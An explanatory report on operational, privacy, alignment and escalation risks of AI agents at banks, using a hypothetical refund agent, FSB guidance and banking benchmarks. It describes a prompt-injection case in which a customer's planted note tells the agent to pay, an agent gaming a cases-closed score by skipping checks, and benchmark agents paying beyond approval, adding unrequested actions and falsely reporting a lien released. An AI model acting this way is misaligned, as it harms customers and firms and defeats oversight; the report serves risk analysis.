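# Operational, data-privacy, alignment and escalation risks of AI agents in financial firms

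## What AI agents do in financial firms, and the four kinds of risk

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps, with limited human involvement. Banks, insurers, brokers and asset managers now use agents to look for fraud, deal with customers and do back-office work on payments and claims. In some of these jobs the agent only drafts something for an employee to read, but in others the firm lets it amend records, write to customers or move money in live systems, where a mistake can take effect before anyone has looked at it.

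*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), similarly defines agents as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently. The FSB coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setters. The degree of independence varies, and in several of the draft's case studies, employees review the software's output before it takes effect.

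### The parts of an agent and how it works

The core of an AI agent is a language model, software trained on very large amounts of text that takes in text and produces more of it. An outside company usually supplies this as a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many different products run on, and the financial firm builds the rest of the agent around it.

The rest of the agent consists of instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Instructions are text in which the firm sets out the job and its rules. Tools are software the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a payment system or a customer database. Memory is information the agent stores and reads again later, in the same case or in others. Permissions are what the agent is technically able to do in each system, which may be more than the firm authorised. For example, a bank can instruct an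 agent to look only at the account in dispute but give it a login that opens every account. The agent then has permission to open them all, and the instruction does not technically prevent it from doing so.

The agent works in a cycle. The model reads its instructions and the case so far, then produces a plan and a first request, which names a tool and the input to send to it in a fixed format. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model has read. The model reads the longer text, changes the plan if necessary and produces the next request. The cycle continues until the model produces a message that the job is done or the software reaches a limit on steps or time.

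Because the model chooses each step, nobody has set the exact path of a case in advance. The model receives everything it works from, such as the bank's rules, a customer's letter or a database entry, as text in one running record. A misreading at step six may still be in that record at step thirty, by which time it looks like an established fact.

Older software shares some of these traits, so it can be hard to distinguish from agents. A chatbot answers a person in words, and a wrong answer causes harm only if someone acts on it. It becomes an agent once the firm connects it to tools and lets it work through several steps. A product's name is a poor guide to the difference. The FSB notes that chatbots and virtual assistants at financial firms can handle payments and loan requests as well as routine questions.

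Scripted automation acts in live systems, but it follows steps set by a programmer. When a record arrives in an unexpected form, a script stops or makes the same error every time, and either way a programmer can find the line responsible. An agent tries something else, which makes it both useful and risky. Many products that contain AI still work like scripts. The FSB's draft describes a large insurer that receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary underwriting assessment. Its software now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, down from one to three days, and underwriters review the draft. On the FSB's account, the software follows the same path every time, from incoming email to finished draft.

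Trading algorithms are the closest precedent for software that commits a firm's money at high speed with nobody watching each decision. Their inputs are mostly numbers, and their outputs are limited to orders to buy, sell or cancel. A firm can test such an algorithm on years of past prices before it trades, and can cap its orders with a simple check. An agent that handles customers' complaints is harder to test and limit in these ways, because its input is open-ended text and what can go wrong depends on which tools it has. In June, the FSB found little evidence of firms using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) for fully autonomous trading, although firms are exploring agents that link the tasks around a trade, such as scanning news, generating signals and preparing instructions for execution.

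### How far firms use agents

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) draws on a worldwide survey and is the best starting point for the industry as a whole. According to the Singapore news outlet CNA, 52% of the survey's financial-sector respondents reported active adoption of agentic AI, with 23% "scaling or transforming" and 29% piloting. CNA presents the 23% as a share of the adopters, but 23 and 29 add up to 52, so both figures are almost certainly shares of all respondents. If so, just under a quarter of respondents had taken agents beyond a pilot, and more than half of the adopters were still piloting them. Fintech News Switzerland reports from the same survey that 81% were adopting AI of any kind and 40% were at an advanced stage.

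The 52% also depends on who answered the survey. The Centre collected 628 responses from 151 countries between October 2025 and January 2026, some of them from AI vendors and regulators. FinTech Global's *FinTechs dominate customer-facing AI use cases with mobile money gap widest* counts 203 fintechs (technology-led financial firms) and 149 traditional institutions. If the 52% is based on those 352 firms, about 80 of them have gone beyond a pilot. Fintechs make up 58% of that base, and their AI adoption differs from that of traditional institutions. The survey found the widest gap in mobile money, where 51% of fintechs had adopted AI, compared with 26% of traditional institutions. The 52% therefore can't be read as the share of large banks using agents. The fieldwork is also several months old, so the figure could now be too low, or too high if many pilots were abandoned.

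The university's own summary, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the same 52% as "already experimenting with agentic AI", and adds that AI has so far affected efficiency, not business models. Experimenting includes trying an agent on a test database, and it would be a stretch to class a firm that has done only that with one whose agent pays customers.

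Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, a feature for the trade publication Risk.net, write that claims of AI adoption deserve some scepticism because there is no clear definition and no way to gauge the return on investment. Survey respondents might well disagree, for example, on whether the insurer's drafting software counts as an agent. Figures on related questions also vary widely. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) cites research from the payments news site's own research arm, which found that 95% of large financial firms had widely deployed or embedded newer AI tools in data and technology processes. Another study from the same arm found a 25% adoption rate for AI in "API orchestration and integration", the work of connecting programs so that one can call another. An agent that acts in live systems depends on such connections, so the 25%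 may be the more useful number, though neither figure measures the use of agents.

The FSB's draft describes a fraud-detection agent at a large internationally active bank. The bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day across transactions, card and online payments, and its digital channels. Its own data science and engineering teams then took three months to build an agent that runs continuously on this data. The agent identifies suspicious patterns, assesses their severity, analyses the context and drafts a detection rule to intercept the threat. The bank's fraud analytics team reviews and approves every new rule before it takes effect. According to the FSB, the agent has helped write or revise three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year were more than 20% lower than a year earlier, which the FSB attributes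 partly to the agent.

The 20% figure needs some caution because the FSB gives no comparison group, and fraud losses change from year to year for reasons unrelated to any agent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026), a law firm's digest, describes the case studies in the FSB's final report as illustrating benefits "reported by firms", which is also a fair description of this case study from the draft. The case study is better evidence of how the bank divides the work, with the agent proposing rules and people deciding whether to approve them. Each approval still affects many payments, because the bank processes millions a day and a rule applies to every payment that matches it.

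Evidence of agents acting alone on smaller matters is harder to find. CNA reports that financial firms already use agents in customer service and back-office functions, but does not say what those agents may do on their own. The June draft suggested that firms require human approval for high-risk actions, such as financial transactions above certain thresholds. This implies that someone expected agents to make smaller transactions without approval.

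### A refund agent

To see what can go wrong, suppose a bank has an agent that settles disputed payments, such as card payments that customers say were fraudulent or were for goods that never arrived. The agent handles 2,000 cases in a ten-hour day and takes about 40 steps on each. It pays an average of £300 per case, counting refused claims as zero, and is allowed to pay up to £5,000 without anyone's approval.

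Suppose a customer disputes a £300 payment to a furniture shop for a table. The agent reads her message and plans what it needs to find out. It looks up the payment in the card system, then any earlier claim in the dispute system, then any refund already made in the shop's transactions. It compares the results with the bank's rules. If the claim meets the rules, the agent pays her, updates the case, writes her a letter and stores a note about the shop for later cases. If the rules do not settle the matter, it should refer the case to a person.

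At this pace a case closes every 18 seconds, and the agent takes 80,000 steps a day. Forty steps would hardly fit into 18 seconds, so the bank runs many copies side by side: if a case takes six minutes, about twenty are open at any moment. The money comes to £60,000 an hour and £600,000 a day. The £5,000 limit applies to each payment, however, and does nothing about the total. An agent that went badly wrong and paid the maximum every time could send out £10 million in a day without once breaking its limit. (A real bank might well add a daily cap. This one has not.)

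### One wrong refund, four kinds of risk

Now let the £300 refund be wrong. The shop had already returned the customer's money, and the bank pays her a second time.

Perhaps the agent misread the record. The record has two lines for £300 on neighbouring days, one for the purchase and one for the shop's refund, and the agent mistook the refund for a second purchase. It was pursuing the goal the bank wanted but got a fact wrong. This is operational risk, the risk of loss because an agent pursuing the right goal acts wrongly, exceeds its authority by mistake, or stops working. It includes failures that involve no wrong payment, such as 400 disputes going unanswered because the outside company's foundation model is down for two hours.

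Or perhaps the agent read everything correctly. The bank scores it on cases closed per day, a proxy measure (a measurable stand-in) for what the bank wants, which is disputes settled both quickly and correctly. Looking up the shop's refunds takes six extra steps. Each time the bank's engineers adjusted the agent, they kept the version that closed the most cases, and the version they ended up with skips the lookup on small claims. This is an example of alignment risk, the risk that an agent competently pursues something other than what the firm intends. It can happen without a malfunction, malice or a hidden plan, and the fault may lie mostly with the people who chose the score.

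Both of these are operational risk in the broad sense bank regulators use, which covers losses from failed processes, people and systems and from outside events. The bank's accountants would book the £300 as an operational loss either way. The narrower sense is useful because the two failures need different fixes. A rough test is whether a more capable agent would have made the same payment. An agent that was better at reading would have recognised the second line as a refund and paid nothing, but one that was better at closing cases would have skipped the lookup at least as often. A bank that responds to every wrong refund by buying a stronger model will therefore fix the misreading and may make the skipping worse.

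In another version of this case, the customer manipulates the agent. Her message includes a sentence made to look like a note from the bank's disputes team, saying that a colleague has already checked the shop's refunds and the agent should pay at once. This is prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Prompt injection is a cause, and the kind of risk that results depends on how the text affects the agent. If the agent still aims to settle the dispute correctly but has accepted a false statement, the loss is operational. If it drops that aim and carries out the customer's wishes instead, it is competently pursuing something the bank never intended. This meets the definition of alignment risk, even though the bank's scoring did not cause it. The distinction is a fine one, and a bank will usually care more about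 preventing prompt injection than about classifying the result.

All of these refunds appear in the ledger as £300 paid to the same account on the same day. The bank needs the record of the agent's steps to tell them apart, and even that may not be enough, because a single skipped lookup could be a slip or a habit. Patterns across many cases help more. Misreadings should occur mostly in records with an odd layout, whereas skipped lookups should become more common when the bank raises its target for closed cases.

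Data-privacy risk is the risk that an agent collects, uses, keeps or discloses personal or confidential data improperly. An agent handling a customer's refund might open the account of another customer with the same surname while searching for the payment, then list two of that person's purchases in its letter. This is a privacy failure even if the refund is correct, and it is also an operational failure because the agent confused two accounts. Privacy failures can also occur without any data leaving the bank. For example, the agent might find payments to a clinic in the customer's history and improperly store a note about her health for use in later cases.

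Finally, let other systems act on the wrong refund. The bank's dispute records now hold a confirmed complaint against the furniture shop. A separate fraud system counts confirmed complaints, and after a few more of them it blocks payments to the shop. Customers who had paid deposits cannot complete their orders, and they dispute the deposits. Those disputes go to the refund agent, which finds in its memory a note that this shop has a bad record, and pays. Escalation risk is the risk that one fault grows as other systems, agents or firms act on it. (Call centres often use "escalation" for handing a case to a supervisor. That is a referral, and its effect ought to be nearly the opposite.)

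Operational, data-privacy and alignment risk describe what goes wrong, while escalation describes how it grows. Escalation has to start from a fault, but the fault can be of any kind. The fraud system would have counted the complaint in the same way whether the agent had misread the record, skipped the lookup or obeyed the customer's planted sentence. The size of the escalation also has little to do with the size of the original fault. A £300 error can shut a shop out of a bank's payments, while a £5,000 error may stay at £5,000 if no other system reads it.

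One incident can involve several kinds of risk. For example, a planted sentence might lead an agent to send a customer a letter containing a stranger's data, and a second system might then copy that letter into other files. This incident would need at least two labels. A bank's incident register works better if it allows several labels per incident rather than only one, although the totals by kind will then exceed the number of incidents.

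### The FSB's list of agentic risks

The FSB groups the same risks by their consequences. In the central passage of its final report, published on 15 October 2026 and quoted by PYMNTS, it says that highly autonomous agents may act unpredictably or outside intended boundaries, which can lead to unauthorised or erroneous actions, data security incidents and disruption to connected systems. According to CNA, the June draft had a similar list that included illegal actions, along with a warning that such risks can "materialise at great speed".

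This classification is more practical for a supervisor, or for a bank on the day of an incident, because the bank could report the second £300 as an erroneous action the same afternoon but might need weeks to find out whether a misreading or the scoring caused it. "Data security incidents" also includes the corruption or loss of records, which doesn't fit naturally under privacy. The four kinds also leave out the FSB's point about change over time. PYMNTS quotes the final report as warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. The refund agent that passed its tests in March may behave differently in June, after it has been given two new tools and a rewritten set of instructions.

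The list is weaker on causes. It uses one phrase for both the misread record and the skipped lookup, and the phrase fits the skipped lookup badly. The payment was under £5,000, so the agent did not exceed its payment limit. The bank usually does owe the customer the money, so most of the refunds that the agent pays without checking are not errors. The FSB is aware of this problem but deals with it outside the list. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final guidance replaced the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" with advice that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways. This describes alignment risk without naming it. The change seems right. Human employees also cut corners to meet targets, but their managers know from a lifetime of experience how people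 do it, and that experience may not help them predict what an agent will do.

On privacy, "data security incidents" would probably not cover the note about the clinic, since nobody broke in and no data got out. "Disruption to connected systems" suggests systems that stop, but in the furniture shop's case every system kept running, and the harm came from their processing a false entry as normal. The phrase also does not obviously cover damage that spreads from one firm to another. The FSB addresses that in a 2024 list of ways AI in general could threaten financial stability. As the FSB's June draft restates it, the list includes dependence on a concentrated group of outside suppliers and correlations in markets, both of which can arise without any one firm's agent doing anything its owner would notice.

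## Operational risk: wrong actions, excess permissions and outages

Bank regulators define operational risk by the causes of a loss. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Definitions and application*, a chapter of the international capital rules for banks, covers losses from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, but not strategic or reputational risk. If the refund agent pays a customer correctly but writes her a letter so cold that she moves her account elsewhere, the definition does not cover the bank's loss.

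Processes, people and systems are separate items in that list, but an agent has features of all three. It is a system, it does work that people used to do, and it decides some of the steps in the process as it runs. A bank normally controls a process by writing it down, testing it and checking that staff and software follow it. With an agent, the bank can test only some of the possible paths, and the agent may handle the same dispute differently a second time and reach a different result. The bank can still set in advance what each tool will accept and what the agent has permission to do, so much of the work of controlling operational risk shifts to setting those limits.

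### How a case goes wrong

Some of the most detailed evidence on wrong actions comes from simulated banks. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) set 50 banking tasks for agents built on four current models: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and xAI's Grok 4.7. Each model attempted each task eight times, for 1,600 attempts in total. The agents had to post transactions, obtain approvals and keep accurate records as well as find the right answer. The paper is a single-author preprint, its tasks are private, and AI models did part of the grading, so the overall scores call for some caution. The individual errors are easier to trust because most appear as specific amounts in specific accounts.

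Some errors were misreadings. In one task the agent had to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners, one of whom was also taking over $275 still owed to the business. Opus and Sol got this right in all eight attempts. Gemini got it wrong in all eight and Grok in seven, apparently because they left out the $275. The wrong divisions gave one partner $165 too much at the others' expense. All fifteen still added up to exactly $40,000, so a check on the total would not have caught them.

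An agent can also choose the wrong tool or send the right tool the wrong input. The software that runs a tool can easily check the format of a request, but a correctly formatted request may still make no sense. If the refund agent sends an amount in pence to a tool that expects pounds, a £30 claim becomes a £3,000 payment, which is still under the £5,000 limit. Two requests that each look correct can also produce a wrong result together. In another Bank-World task, all four models charged a customer twice for the same fees, in 27 of 32 attempts. The agents credited the customer with an amount net of fees, then collected the fees again as a separate transaction. In 23 of those attempts, the customer ended up $344.20 short.

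The order of actions matters too. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, simulated customer service at a fintech company in a set of tasks called τ-Banking. In one of them a customer wants to dispute a payment and also to raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending. Many agents simply took the requests in the order in which the customer made them. Shi and colleagues put about 5% of failures down to ordering mistakes of this sort, and about 23% to inefficient searching and unjustified assumptions, such as taking a general question about accounts to be about credit cards. (AI models wrote the explanations behind these percentages, so they are rough.)

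Agents also act on facts that nobody has established. One Bank-World customer had sold a truck and was repaying the loan on it, so the agent had to ask another department to release the bank's claim on the title. In one attempt, Grok told the customer that the claim had been released when Grok had only requested it. It also put $10,105.91 into the customer's operating account after noting that nobody had said how much of the money should go there. The refund agent would make the same mistake if it wrote "the shop has confirmed that it made no refund" when it had only sent the shop a question.

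Agents can also cause problems when they retry an action. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in business software, includes one case of duplicate execution and another in which an agent timed out in a loop of retries. Both can start with a lost reply. If the payment system pays £300 but its confirmation never arrives, the agent receives an error and tries again, and the customer gets £600. The standard fix is to attach a unique reference to each payment so that the payment system ignores a second request with the same reference. This works only if the ordinary software around the model assigns the reference, because an agent might make up a new one for each attempt, and the system would then pay again. A loop that involves no payment does less harm but still holds up the queue. The refund operation has about twenty cases open at any moment, so twenty stuck cases would halt it,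 and 200 new disputes would pile up every hour.

The damage an error does depends largely on the agent's permissions. In one Bank-World task, the agent had authority to pay instalments of $6,720 and $4,760 to two suppliers. In five of eight attempts, Opus paid off the full balances, $21,320 too much each time, and the payment tool did not block the payments. Across nine tasks, models also made payments without approval, or for a different amount from the one approved, in 41 of the 255 attempts that went ahead with a transaction (17 by Gemini, 13 by Sol, 11 by Opus and none by Grok). In one of these, Gemini read that approval for a higher amount was still pending, then transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650. The written rule did not prevent these payments, but a payment tool that looked up the approval itself would have stopped them, whatever the model produced.

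Wide permissions also let agents take actions the customer did not request. *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from τ-Banking's developer, Sierra, describes agents that did everything required and then something extra, such as opening a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card. An agent without permission to open fraud disputes could not have done this.

Some of these actions are easy to undo. A bank can usually correct a wrong credit to its own customer's account. It cannot unsend a letter, and once money has reached another bank, getting it back may depend on the recipient. Changes to records look reversible but may not be. In 31 of 32 attempts at an equipment-financing task in Bank-World, the agents overwrote an existing review note and lost its statement that supporting materials were already attached for the decision-maker. Unless the system keeps old versions, nobody can later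 tell that the statement existed.

### Supplier changes and outages

If the supplier of the foundation model replaces it with a new version, the agent's behaviour changes even if the bank hasn't changed the instructions or tools. The new version may be better on average but worse at the bank's work. Bank-World's results vary a great deal from task to task. For example, Sol completed a task about holding funds and verifying their recipient in all eight attempts, while Grok never did. Grok completed a task with amended instructions six times, while Sol never did.

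Models differ between suppliers, and also between successive versions from the same supplier. Sierra counted 19.4 searches per task for GPT-5.2 and 9.1 for GPT-5.5, which scored 12 percentage points higher. It also found that Claude Opus 4.7 was less prone than Opus 4.6 to add unrequested actions. Both changes were improvements, but a bank that had written its instructions to restrain the older model might find that the newer one does too little. If the supplier does not announce the change, the bank may not think to test for this.

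An outage is easier to notice, but people then have to take over the disputes. If each dispute takes a person 20 minutes, replacing the refund agent takes 67 people, and a bank that has moved those people to other jobs has no one to do the work. An outage can also do more harm in the middle of a case than between cases. If the agent stops after paying a customer but before updating the case, the refund looks unpaid, and whoever picks up the case may pay it again. The restart procedure therefore has to begin by checking the payment system's records.

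The Financial Stability Board's June draft includes a practice on outside suppliers that covers performance, transparency, data quality, concentration and business continuity. A bank can apply it by paying for a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, rerunning its tests before any upgrade, and keeping a second model ready. The second model needs its own tests because the models in Bank-World performed unevenly. This backup also may not help if many firms turn to the same supplier at once.

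### How small errors add up

If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors at different steps are independent, a case of *n* steps contains at least one error with probability 1 − *pⁿ*. The refund agent takes 40 steps per case and handles 2,000 cases a day. At *p* = 0.999, about 3.9% of its cases contain an error, or 78 a day. At *p* = 0.99, the share is 33%, or 662 a day. Even at *p* = 0.9999, about eight cases a day would contain an error.

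Longer jobs are more likely to contain an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of *p* = 0.99, where the chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, spoke of plans to deploy agents during 2026 that run on their own for hours. He also said that longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. At the refund agent's pace of 40 steps in six minutes, an hour's work is 400 steps. With *p* = 0.999, about a third of such runs would contain an error.

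An error does not always cause a loss. The agent might look up the wrong month, find nothing and look again, which takes a few extra seconds. It might also refuse a valid claim, in which case the customer bears the loss unless she complains. The figure of 78 counts all cases with an error, so the bank has to find out separately how many led to a wrong payment or refusal.

The same arithmetic shows why an unannounced model change can go unnoticed. If an update lowers *p* from 0.999 to 0.998, the number of faulty cases rises from 78 to 154 a day. A team that reviews 50 random cases a day will then find about four with errors instead of two. But it already found four or more about once every eight days under the old model, so one such day is weak evidence of a change. The team would probably need several days to be confident that anything had changed, and there would be about 76 extra faulty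 cases on each of those days.

### Whether errors are independent

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats *pⁿ* as only a baseline, because an agent can recover from an error and because dependence between errors can put the true figure well above or below it. At *p* = 0.999, the refund agent makes about 80 wrong steps a day. These could fall in 80 different cases or, if every step in an affected case were wrong, in two.

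Cases also differ in difficulty. Suppose a tenth of disputes are hard, with *p* = 0.9909 per step, and the rest are easy, with *p* = 0.9999. The average *p* is still 0.999. The number of faulty cases falls only from 78 to 68, but 61 of the 68 are among the 200 hard disputes. A bank that can tell which disputes are hard should review those closely rather than sample all 2,000 evenly.

If a check catches and corrects nine out of ten wrong steps before they take effect, an agent with *p* = 0.99 performs like one with *p* = 0.999, and the day's 662 faulty cases fall to 78. The evidence is mixed on whether agents correct their own mistakes unaided. The research organisation METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), observed that newer models were much better than an early GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. But *Dependable Long-Horizon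 LLM Agents* cites 2,518 recorded runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. This is a reason to build the check into the tools instead of relying on the agent to review its own work.

Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that METR's results fit a constant rate of failure for each minute the task would take a person. By 2026, he had concluded that the rate probably declines. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) argues that it increases.

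*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is high for some tasks and low for others. As tasks get longer, almost all the remaining successes come from the tasks with low rates, so the overall failure rate appears to decline even though the rate within each task is constant. Zhao proposes running each task more than once. If the rate is constant, two successes in a row on a ten-minute task are as likely as one success on a twenty-minute task, because the total risk is the same. If the rate rises during a task, the twenty-minute run carries more risk than the two ten-minute runs, so the two shorter successes are more likely.

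Zhao applied this test to METR's public data, which come from tasks outside finance. For five frontier models in an earlier release of the data, the results are evidence against a constant or declining failure rate, but only under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In a newer release, the answer depends on how the researchers obtained the human task times. Zhao adds that the same pattern could appear just because human time is a loose measure of difficulty. A bank does not need to wait for an answer, because it can measure its agent on whole cases instead of calculating from single-step results, and run each test case several times.

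### Reliability on financial tasks

A bank needs to measure both the probability that an agent completes a task in one attempt and the probability that it completes the same task in all *k* attempts. Researchers often write the second as pass^k.

τ-Banking has 97 tasks. In each one the agent talks to a simulated customer, searches about 700 documents for the bank's rules and changes records in a database. A task needs 9.5 tool calls on average, and the longest needs 33. The grading is strict but fairly objective. As *Learning on the Job* (2026) explains, a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one, and only one of the 97 tasks involves an AI judge. Bank-World has 25 tasks with a single instruction and 25 in which a simulated employee supplies information and changes the instructions along the way.

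Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests agents on research, not on taking actions in live systems. Its 927 questions cover the work of a junior analyst, such as comparing companies' filings or building a valuation model, and the published scores come from a private set of 450. Each model answers the questions three times, and its scores are averaged. An answer can earn partial credit unless it misses an essential fact.

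| Benchmark | Best model in one attempt | One attempt | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Banking (Shi and colleagues, March 2026) | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 13.4% (four attempts, different search method) |
| τ-Banking (Sierra, later in 2026) | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (four attempts) |
| Bank-World, single instruction (Rupawalla, October 2026) | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 32.0% (eight attempts) |
| Bank-World, changing instructions (Rupawalla, October 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 8.0% (eight attempts) |
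| Finance Agent v2 (Vals AI, June 2026) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9%, with partial credit | Not reported |

Scores on τ-Banking have since risen further. By 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had scored 51.3% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a separate run of the test, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a percentage point behind. The best score has roughly doubled in nine months, although the set-ups differ. Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, still completed only 39.7% of tasks.

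On Finance Agent v2, every model answered fewer than 46% of questions perfectly, and the best score on financial modelling was about 23%. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 64.4% on the previous edition (Vals AI, *Finance Agent v1.1*, 2026). Scores are lower on v2 because the questions are harder and the marking is stricter.

These numbers do not predict how often an agent would fail at routine refunds. Benchmark designers choose difficult tasks because easy ones do not show differences between models, while a bank can start with its easiest cases. Sierra notes that leading models routinely pass 80% on the older tests in the same family, which cover airlines, shops and telecoms. Still, if tool calls were independent, a score of 51.3% on tasks with 9.5 calls would imply about 93% success per call. That is well below 99% or 99.9%, and a bank that assumes such figures should have evidence from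 its own cases.

Many of the failures are also omissions. In the single-instruction half of Bank-World, the agents reached an acceptable main decision in 574 of 800 attempts but left required actions undone in 173 of them. If an agent correctly upholds a customer's dispute but doesn't issue the payment, the customer will complain and an employee will have to finish the job. This is costly, but it is a different kind of failure from paying the wrong person.

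Sol passed 55% of its attempts at single-instruction tasks. If it had the same chance on every task, it would pass all eight attempts on fewer than 1% of tasks, but it did so on 32%. It could do some tasks reliably and others hardly at all. On the tasks with changing instructions, Sol and Grok had fairly similar average pass rates, 42.5% and 36.5%, but Sol's failures were more concentrated in particular tasks. Sol passed every attempt on five of the 25 tasks and none on eleven, while Grok passed at least once on 22 tasks but did not pass every attempt on any task. A bank could use testing to find the jobs Sol cannot do and keep them for people. Grok would fail some of the time on almost any job, so a single successful trial would be little evidence that it would succeed on the next case.

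### Mistakes in live use and the human comparison

All of this evidence comes from benchmark tests, and none of it documents a mistake by an agent in a financial firm's live systems. Such mistakes could be common without becoming public. Most would be small, and a bank has little reason to publicise a wrong refund that it has already corrected. The accounts would not show them either, because the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision places operational losses under "other operating expenses", along with fines and settlements, with no separate line for losses that an agent caused. The customer may not know that an agent handled her case, and the bank may not know that the agent was at fault, especially if an employee approved the result. The FSB's case studies come from real firms, but they are meant to illustrate sound practice, so they are a poor source of evidence about failures.

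A thin public record of incidents is therefore weak evidence that agents are safe. The record might also be thin because firms are cautious, since those that let agents only draft or propose actions will catch many errors before they take effect. Supervisors are better able than outsiders to tell these explanations apart, because they can ask firms for internal incident records. Those records would need to show whether an agent took the action, which model version it used, and who, if anyone, reviewed the action.

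An agent's error rate should be compared with that of the people who would otherwise do the work. The benchmarks offer little evidence of how often people make mistakes. Two reviewers confirmed that every τ-Banking task could be solved with the right documents and tools, but they didn't measure how often a busy clerk would get the tasks right. Zhao cites estimates by Hamilton (2026) in which the failure rate falls more steeply over the course of a task for humans than for AI models. That would fit with people being better at catching their own mistakes, but Zhao's objection to reading such curves also applies to these estimates. A bank can make a better comparison by giving its staff and the agent the same past disputes and having reviewers grade the results without knowing which are the agent's.

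The refund agent and human clerks could have the same error rate and still pose different risks. Fifty clerks who each handle 40 disputes a day and get 3.9% of them wrong would also produce 78 faulty cases a day. But clerks have different habits and blind spots, and they talk to each other, so one may notice what another has missed. The twenty or so copies of the refund agent run on the same model with the same instructions. If a card company changes the layout of its records and the model misreads the new one, every copy is liable to make the same mistake on every such record until someone notices. But the bank can then correct all the copies with a single change, which is much faster than retraining fifty people.

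## Data-privacy risk: what an agent reads, keeps and passes on

A privacy failure can happen without a security breach, which is a failure of protection that lets someone see, take, change or destroy data without authority. When the refund agent stores its note about the clinic, the bank's security systems log only an approved program reading an approved record. This is still a privacy failure, because the bank holds the customer's payment records to run her account and the agent has used them to make a medical note. The letter that lists a stranger's purchases is both a privacy failure and a security breach, because the data reached someone with no right to it.

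A bank that watches only for breaches will miss other privacy risks from agents. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, published its early views on agents in January 2026. One chapter, *Data protection and privacy risks*, warns that agents may seek out new personal information without the person's knowledge, or reuse information that the firm collected for something else. The ICO also gives examples of poorly built agents, including some with no clear purpose and some connected to databases that their tasks do not need. Both kinds could pass a security test, because neither involves an intruder.

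A firm is responsible for what its agent does with data. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), an article on the call for evidence that the ICO opened in October, quotes one of the regulator's directors as saying that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". Formal guidance is due in spring 2027, according to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data* (Malcolm, 2026), a blog post by an ICO executive director.

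### Where one refund case sends personal data

A customer disputes a £300 charge for a table. She writes that it never arrived, and that she couldn't chase the shop because she was in hospital. The software around the model puts her whole message into the running record, where it stays for all 40 steps. This is a failure because the software collects more than the job needs, before the agent has made any choice. A filter could remove the sentence about the hospital, but that sentence may explain why her claim was late.

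The foundation model usually runs on the supplier's computers, so the record leaves the bank. The model retains nothing between requests, so the software normally sends the full text each time. If the agent reads a bank statement at step 3, the supplier receives it 37 times before the case closes. The supplier might keep the data or train its models on it. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, notes that a model that serves several jobs can become a collection point for the personal data in all of them. It recommends that such a model store almost nothing about the content of requests.

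Removing names before sending the record may not be enough to make it anonymous. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026), a legal commentary, describes draft guidelines on anonymisation issued in July by the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators. Under the draft, if the bank can still work out who the customer is, the data also counts as personal data for a supplier that handles it on the bank's instructions. Many software contracts let suppliers use "anonymised" customer data to improve their own products, but according to the commentary, suppliers could no longer rely on those clauses in these cases. The bank may also struggle to find out what happens to the data further along the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single company in an AI supply chain fully understands how the whole system works.

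An agent's tool calls can return far more data than it needs. Suppose the only lookup tool returns a year's statement. At 60 payments a month, that is 720 lines, of which the agent needs two, the purchase and the shop's refund. At 2,000 cases a day, the model would read 1.44 million lines, nearly all irrelevant, and some would show which clinic a customer attends or where she worships. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event, which can be done by downloading the whole list or by asking the organiser about that one person. The bank's equivalent of asking about one person is a tool that takes a shop and a date range and returns only the matching payments. If ordinary software also fixes the account number at the start of the case, the agent can't look up the account of a stranger with the same surname.

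Tool calls also send data out. If the agent asks the shop whether it returned the money and pastes in the customer's message, the shop learns that she was in hospital.

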